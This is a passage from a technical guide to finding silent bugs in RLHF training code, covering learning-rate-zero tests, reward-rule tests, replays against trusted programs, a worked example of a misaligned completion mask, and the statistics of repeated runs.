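| 6. Train repeatedly on one batch | a few hundred steps | missing or reversed gradients | wrong targets, sampling faults |
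| 7. Replay recorded rollouts in a trusted program | a few steps in two programs | errors in advantages, loss, gradients and optimiser | sampling faults, errors that both programs share |
| 8. Swap one component at a time | several short runs | each part that still works after the swap | faults that need two parts together |
| 9. Rerun with one change | one run at the original scale | a wrong diagnosis | a second, smaller fault |
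| 10. Keep the test as an assertion | milliseconds per batch | a return of the same fault | new faults |

### Save the batch, then read it

A batch is small enough to save every time. For 512 responses of 1,024 tokens, six arrays of 32-bit numbers (token ids, mask, position indices, old log-probabilities, rewards and advantages) take about 13 MB. The weights and optimiser state are far larger, but repeating the failing step exactly requires a copy of them from just before it. The record also needs the random seeds, settings and library versions.

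The saved batch can also expose a defective GPU. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) studies GPUs at ByteDance that return wrong results without raising an error. Many of them passed general stress tests and failed only on particular training data. ByteDance therefore replays the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, a method that has handled 40 production incidents. An RLHF engineer can rerun the saved batch on a second GPU of the same type. If the program is deterministic and the results differ, the hardware is the first thing to check.

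Reading the text comes before checking the arithmetic because errors in the text can do the most damage. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on medical questions with two independent programs and found 17 faults. A difference in text formatting between the programs changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. Their training was supervised, but an RLHF program formats its prompts with the same kind of template.

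### Tests without learning

At learning rate 0, every weight must stay bit-for-bit identical to the starting checkpoint. AdamW multiplies its weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay stops too. If a weight changes, something other than the optimiser is writing to it.

Wen and colleagues extend this test to the exported model. They train for one step at learning rate 0, export the model and check that its weights equal the original ones. Then they run the exported model and the original checkpoint in the same inference engine and compare their behaviour. The same method can test the weight transfer in RLHF. One copy of the sampler loads the original checkpoint, the other receives its weights from the trainer, and both score the same batch. Because both copies use the same kernels, ordinary numerical differences between sampler and trainer can't explain a gap between their scores. These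 tests can still miss a loading error if the export happens to reverse it.

In a run with the learning rate set to 0, the policy never changes, so any movement in the mean score comes from the choice of prompts and from random sampling. If the score rises about as much as it does in the real run, the policy in the real run has probably learned nothing.

For the independent log-probabilities, a separate script runs each stored response alone, without padding. Wen and colleagues run their reference on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic, so that it shares no kernels, parallel layout or packing with the program under test. A dozen responses of different lengths are enough to start with, and the pattern of differences often points to the fault:

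| Difference between program and reference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small, on both sides of zero | rounding |
| Only in rows with padding | attention mask or position indices |
| Disappears at another temperature | temperature missing from one of the two |
| Disappears if the reference also leaves out the position shift | missing position shift |
| Disappears after moving the array by one column | array cut at the wrong end |
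| Starts at one token and continues to the end | changed token at that point |
| Large at nearly every token, whatever the settings | wrongly loaded weights or wrong tokenizer |

The reference also must not share the code it is used to check. Tran and Dang compared PyTorch with numbat, a framework written in Zig that shares no code with it. Before training, both gave a loss of 3.672389 on the same data. Tran and Dang also ran numbat from six programming languages, but they count this as only one test of the arithmetic because all six use the same kernels. Many RLHF programs load Hugging Face's model code. A reference script that loads the same code can check the inputs and the slicing, but an error in the model code would appear in both results.

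### Tests with a known answer

Replacing the reward model with a rule tests every step between the score and the weights. The simplest rule gives every response a reward of 1. All advantages in GRPO are then 0, so the first update must leave the policy unchanged if weight decay is off and the policy starts as a copy of the reference.

The next rule should have an obvious best response. For example, it could give a reward of 1 to responses that begin with "The" and 0 to all others. The starting policy must sometimes satisfy the rule. If 10% of its responses do, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one success. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do, so even a correct program would appear stuck. In a correct run, the share of responses that begin with "The" should rise close to 100%. A second rule that rewards short responses tests the end of the response, because the policy can satisfy it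 only by producing the end token earlier.

If both rules work and the run still fails with the real reward model, the fault is probably in the reward model or its input. Rescoring saved responses and testing the reward model on pairs with a known better answer can then show which is at fault.

Training repeatedly on one batch shows whether the gradients reach the weights and point the right way. The result is easiest to interpret with every advantage set to 1 and the clip and KL penalty turned off, because the policy-gradient loss is then the ordinary supervised loss on the stored responses and should fall close to 0.

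A correct program can fail this test for two reasons. If clipping is on, the gradient for a token becomes zero once its ratio passes 1.2, so its log-probability rises by only about 0.18 nats. And if the batch contains eight different responses to the same prompt, the model has to divide its probability among them, so the average loss can't fall below ln 8, or 2.08 nats per response. Using one response per prompt avoids this second limit.

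A falling loss on one batch is weak evidence that the targets are right, because a model can memorise padding or prompt text as easily as a response.

### Comparisons with a working program

In a replay, the engineer gives a trusted program and the suspect one the same stored tokens, rewards and old log-probabilities, then compares their results in the order the programs compute them: advantages, current log-probabilities, loss, gradients and updated weights. The fault is in the step that produces the first differing result, because that step's inputs matched.

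A trusted program can be hard to keep running. OpenAI's original RLHF code, which Huang and colleagues reproduced, runs only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs. It needs a version of TensorFlow that doesn't work on the newer A100, and part of its data is lost. Recording the program's inputs and outputs once makes later comparisons possible without such a machine. The trusted program may also contain errors. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's code has a data-shuffling bug because every GPU uses the same random seed. If they are right, an exact reproduction would have the same bug.

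Sampling faults don't show up in a replay, because it reuses existing responses. Swapping components can reveal them. In the VeXact study, replacing only the sampler prevented the collapse. Hugging Face recommends starting from a working TRL example and changing one thing at a time, such as the model first and then the dataset and the reward model. If a failing program already differs from a working one in many ways, it is quicker to undo half of the differences at once. Four runs are enough to find the faulty difference among 16, but only if a single difference causes the fault.

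Once they suspect a component, Wen and colleagues rerun the failed job with one change and without debugging tools, which add overhead. The second run may have succeeded by chance, so it helps to undo the change afterwards and see whether the fault returns.

Their diagnoses end with the least demanding check that would catch the same problem again. In RLHF, some of these checks should run throughout training. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, recommends monitoring the gap between sampler and trainer continuously, not only when the system is set up.

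### The unshifted mask, step by step

Suppose the score in a GRPO run rises slowly and the responses still begin the way they did at the start of training. The saved batch contains a row with the prompt "usually", the response ", he would" and one padding token. Its completion mask is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.

The engineer prints the tokens and the mask from the saved batch, and they are correct. Printing them just before the loss is computed would have revealed the fault. The first ratio is 1 and the first KL is 0. With the learning rate set to 0, no weights change.

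The independent recomputation is the first test to fail. The log-probability of the padding token in this table is an invented value, and the others are those of GPT-2:

| | , | he | would | Padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, without padding | −3.321 | −4.998 | −3.869 | – | −12.188 |
| Program, before the mask | −3.321 | −4.998 | −3.869 | −11.000 | – |
| Program, after the mask | 0 | −4.998 | −3.869 | −11.000 | −19.867 |

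The program and the reference agree on each response token's log-probability, so the weights, the positions and the shift between outputs and labels are right. Only the total is wrong, and the program does nothing but apply the mask before summing, so the fault is in the mask. The error of −7.679 is exactly the padding token's log-probability minus that of the comma, the first response token, so the mask leaves out the comma and includes the padding.

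The engineer now has to look only for the place where the code cuts the mask:

```python
logits = logits[:, :-1]
labels = token_ids[:, 1:]
mask = completion_mask[:, :-1]
```

The last line cuts the mask at the wrong end. With `completion_mask[:, 1:]` instead, the total is −12.188.

Without the recomputation, the later tests would have given mixed results:

- The rule that rewards short responses works, because the faulty mask still includes the end token.
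- The rule about the first token hardly works, because that token gets no direct gradient.
- Training on one batch looks fine, because the model can memorise the padding along with the rest of the response.
- In a replay, the advantages agree and so does the first loss. Every position in a GRPO response has the same advantage, and both masks select three positions. The gradients are the first result to differ.

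After rerunning the original job with the corrected line, the engineer can add an assertion that `labels[mask == 1]` equals the stored response tokens in the same order. The assertion fails whenever the mask is cut at the wrong end. It doesn't use the model's outputs, so it can't catch a missing shift between outputs and labels. The comparison with reference log-probabilities is still worth keeping for that reason.

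### Plumbline

Wen and colleagues built Plumbline to apply such tests at Amazon under fixed rules. Coding agents choose and run the checks, but they can't change the criteria for evaluating results, and a person confirms each problem.

Each check uses a reference that is independent of the code under test. The references are the files in the model's official release, the framework's declarations and published recipe, exact results from a formula, independent recomputations, and state saved earlier by a run. Independence matters most when a framework has just added support for a new model, because all its settings then share the same new code, and two runs can agree and both be wrong.

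Where rounding can't affect a value, the check requires an exact match. For gradients, Plumbline trains the first few layers of the released model for one step and compares the result with the reference:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{fail if } s > 4\max(F_1, F_2)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of one group of weights, such as the attention weights. $F_1$ is the value of $s$ between two runs with the same settings, and $F_2$ is its value between a bf16 run and a 32-bit run of the reference. Both are noise floors, the differences to expect when nothing is wrong. In steps without a known defect, $s$ was at most 3.44 times the larger floor, and in steps that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times the larger floor. The bound of 4 separates the two groups, but the margin is small and the figures come from only three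 models. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, instead sets its thresholds from a mathematical bound on rounding errors.

When a check's tolerance could be wide enough to hide a real fault, Plumbline injects that fault into a copy of the input and passes the check only if it catches the fault. An RLHF engineer can test a mask check the same way, by shifting one mask by one position and confirming that the check fails. Plumbline also fills every weight with NaN before loading a checkpoint, so any weight the loader skips is obvious. It treats a comparison that can't finish as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

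In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in 13 combinations of models and frameworks, and 32 of them were silent:

| First found by | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, loading, saving, export and optimiser | 26 | 23 |
| One-step gradient checks | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Whole training runs | 21 | 1 |

The checks in the first two rows compare a part of training with a reference, and they account for 29 of the 32 silent problems. "First found" partly reflects the order of the work, since the easiest checks start early. Stronger evidence for these comparisons is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks. Those checks tested only whether a run followed its recipe and stayed stable, so a stricter test of the loss values might have caught more.

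Plumbline's representative workloads were supervised datasets of chats, reasoning and questions about long documents. Its checks of templates, loading, resuming and the optimiser carry over to RLHF because RLHF programs also perform these steps. The gradient check carries over if both programs use the PPO or GRPO loss on a stored batch with fixed advantages. Plumbline describes no checks for rewards, advantages, the KL penalty or the weight transfer to the sampler, so these need the tests with rules, replays and a second copy of the sampler. The proportions may not carry over, because Amazon tested new models soon after release, when errors are most likely.

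### Symptom tables and automated diagnosis

Verma opens his book with a symptom table, which pairs what an engineer notices with a first check. If the reward is zero, he checks the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the reward for correct formatting. If the reward rises while the evaluation falls, he looks at each part of the reward separately. If outputs change after a speed-up, he measures the KL to rollouts from an unquantised sampler.

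This table is quick to use and can save hours when the cause it lists is right. But none of its eight entries covers a run whose metrics look normal, and many mask errors produce such runs. The table is also one author's record of runs on one or a few GPUs with programmatic rewards, so it can't show which causes are common in RLHF. It is best used to choose which test to run first.

RFT-FM tries to automate the step from symptom to cause. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, injected 16 types of fault into 768 reinforcement learning runs on arithmetic problems and added 11 normal runs. RFT-FM compares a run's reward, KL, entropy and response length with those of normal runs, names the most likely fault and asks a language model to change the settings. F1 in this table combines how many faults a method finds with how often its alarms are right:

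| Task | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a run is faulty (F1) | 88% | 74% |
| Naming the type of fault (average F1) | 86% | 42% |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that raised an alarm on all 320 obviously faulty runs and all 11 normal ones would have an F1 of 98%. RFT-FM's reported precision is consistent with a single false alarm, but 11 normal runs are too few to estimate its false alarm rate. The scores for identifying the fault are more informative, and they fall by half when the faults are subtle.

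None of the benchmark's 16 fault types is a mask or position error. The benchmark also excludes silent faults by design, because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs whose metrics showed the expected signs of the fault. The automatic repairs reduced the severity score in 46% of cases, and in the median case the score got 6% worse. Changing settings can't fix a bug in the code, so mistaking a code bug for a settings problem may also delay the right diagnosis.

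*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that looks for broken rules in the running program instead of unusual curves. It derives the rules from example programs that are known to work and checks them at every step. For example, GPUs holding copies of the same layer must keep identical weights. Hugging Face's training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, broke this rule in 2022 because an optimiser applied gradient clipping on only the first GPU. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for 10 days.

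TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). This is much better evidence for early detection than RFT-FM's, though the errors came from deep learning in general. TrainCheck can enforce only rules that its example programs follow, so it probably can't check whether the loss includes the right tokens for a particular chat template.

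Jiang and colleagues also studied the causes of 88 silent errors. User code and the framework each caused 32%, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and the compiler 8%. Most of the cases came from GitHub reports, which may over-represent framework bugs. Even so, an engineer who checks only their own code will miss most of the causes.

### Faults that small or short runs miss

Hugging Face recommends debugging with small models but warns that a small model may be unable to learn a complicated task, in which case the test fails even though the code is correct. Testing on a smaller or simpler model can also miss a fault. The difference between the two versions of Adam did little harm in the smallest GPT-2 but caused KL spikes in the largest, and a dense model can't reveal an error in how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to its experts.

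Cutting the large model down is often safer than replacing it with a small one. Plumbline keeps the first layers of the released model with their real weights, using enough of them to include every type of layer. The settings also have to stay the same. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some attention weights received eight times their correct gradient when the program split each layer across eight GPUs, and a test on one GPU would never run the faulty code. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error in a small language model by splitting its layers across four GPUs. Merging the diverged copies raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

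Failures that appear only on many machines can sometimes be reproduced on one. Wen and colleagues traced an out-of-memory crash on eight nodes (machines with eight GPUs each). A single node gave the same error in about three minutes when it received equally long rows. The cause was an operation whose memory use grew with the square of the row length and did not depend on the number of nodes. However, reproducing hangs in the communication between machines does require several machines.

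Late failures are harder to diagnose. In Plumbline's results, only one silent problem went undetected until a full run, which suggests that most silent faults are present from the start. That is less certain in reinforcement learning, because each update changes the text that the next one learns from. In the VeXact study, however, the late collapse was caused by a disagreement between the sampler and the trainer that was measurable from the beginning. Short tests may therefore still be useful for late failures, but they have to measure the cause rather than the collapse itself.

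An engineer can also resume from a checkpoint just before the decline, so that a late failure appears soon after the restart. This requires restoring the full training state. Plumbline found five silent errors in resuming, including an optimiser that lost its step count. If the failure disappears after a resume, any state that wasn't restored is a clue to the cause.

### Noise and the number of repeats

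Differences between correct runs can look like a fault. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues in which identical runs with the same random seed differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) shows how easily noise hides a fault. Gou and Lu trained PPO on simulated control tasks, with no language models, and corrupted values passing between the simulator and the trainer. They compared each run's final reward with those of ten fault-free runs. Unless the fault corrupted every value it could reach, this comparison caught at most 21% of the faulty runs. On one task, a single wrong value changed the final reward by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146.

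Keeping a record of what each side sent and received detected all 585 faulty runs where it was used, with no false alarms. It added a median of 3% to training time on the simplest task. Most of the policies that passed the reward checks performed normally, so many of the faults those checks missed did little harm in these runs. An RLHF program can keep the same kind of record of the token ids the sampler sends to the trainer and the scores the reward model returns.

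The number of repeats needed depends on the type of comparison. Exact checks of a mask, a set of token ids or the weights at learning rate 0 need one run. For gradients and losses on a stored batch, two identical runs measure the noise, and one comparison is usually enough if the threshold is several times that noise. The optimiser that lost its step count changed the loss by up to 3.7% after a resume, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. That change is more than 100 times the noise, so further repeats would be unnecessary.

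Reward curves from separate runs need more. No general rule for RLHF exists, but ordinary statistics give a guide. If final rewards vary roughly normally between seeds, a single suspect run has to be this far from the average of the normal runs to be significant at the 5% level:

| Normal runs | Distance needed, in estimated standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |

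Five normal runs are a reasonable minimum, because fewer give a poor estimate of the spread and more lower the limit only slowly. Comparing two versions of a program requires repeated runs of both. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs about 4 runs if the difference is three standard deviations, 6 if it is two, 17 if it is one and 64 if it is half of one. Few teams can afford 64 RLHF runs, so it is better to test small differences on stored rollouts, where sampling adds no noise.

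If a fault makes 30% of runs collapse, it takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. One stable run after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

Taking many measurements from one run doesn't replace repeating the run. Tran and Dang compared their two programs at 42 points in training and found an average difference in loss of 0.13%. The difference changed sign 12 times, which they take as evidence that neither program was biased. But 42 independent, unbiased differences would change sign about 20 times. Either neighbouring measurements are related, as expected within a single run, or a small bias remains.
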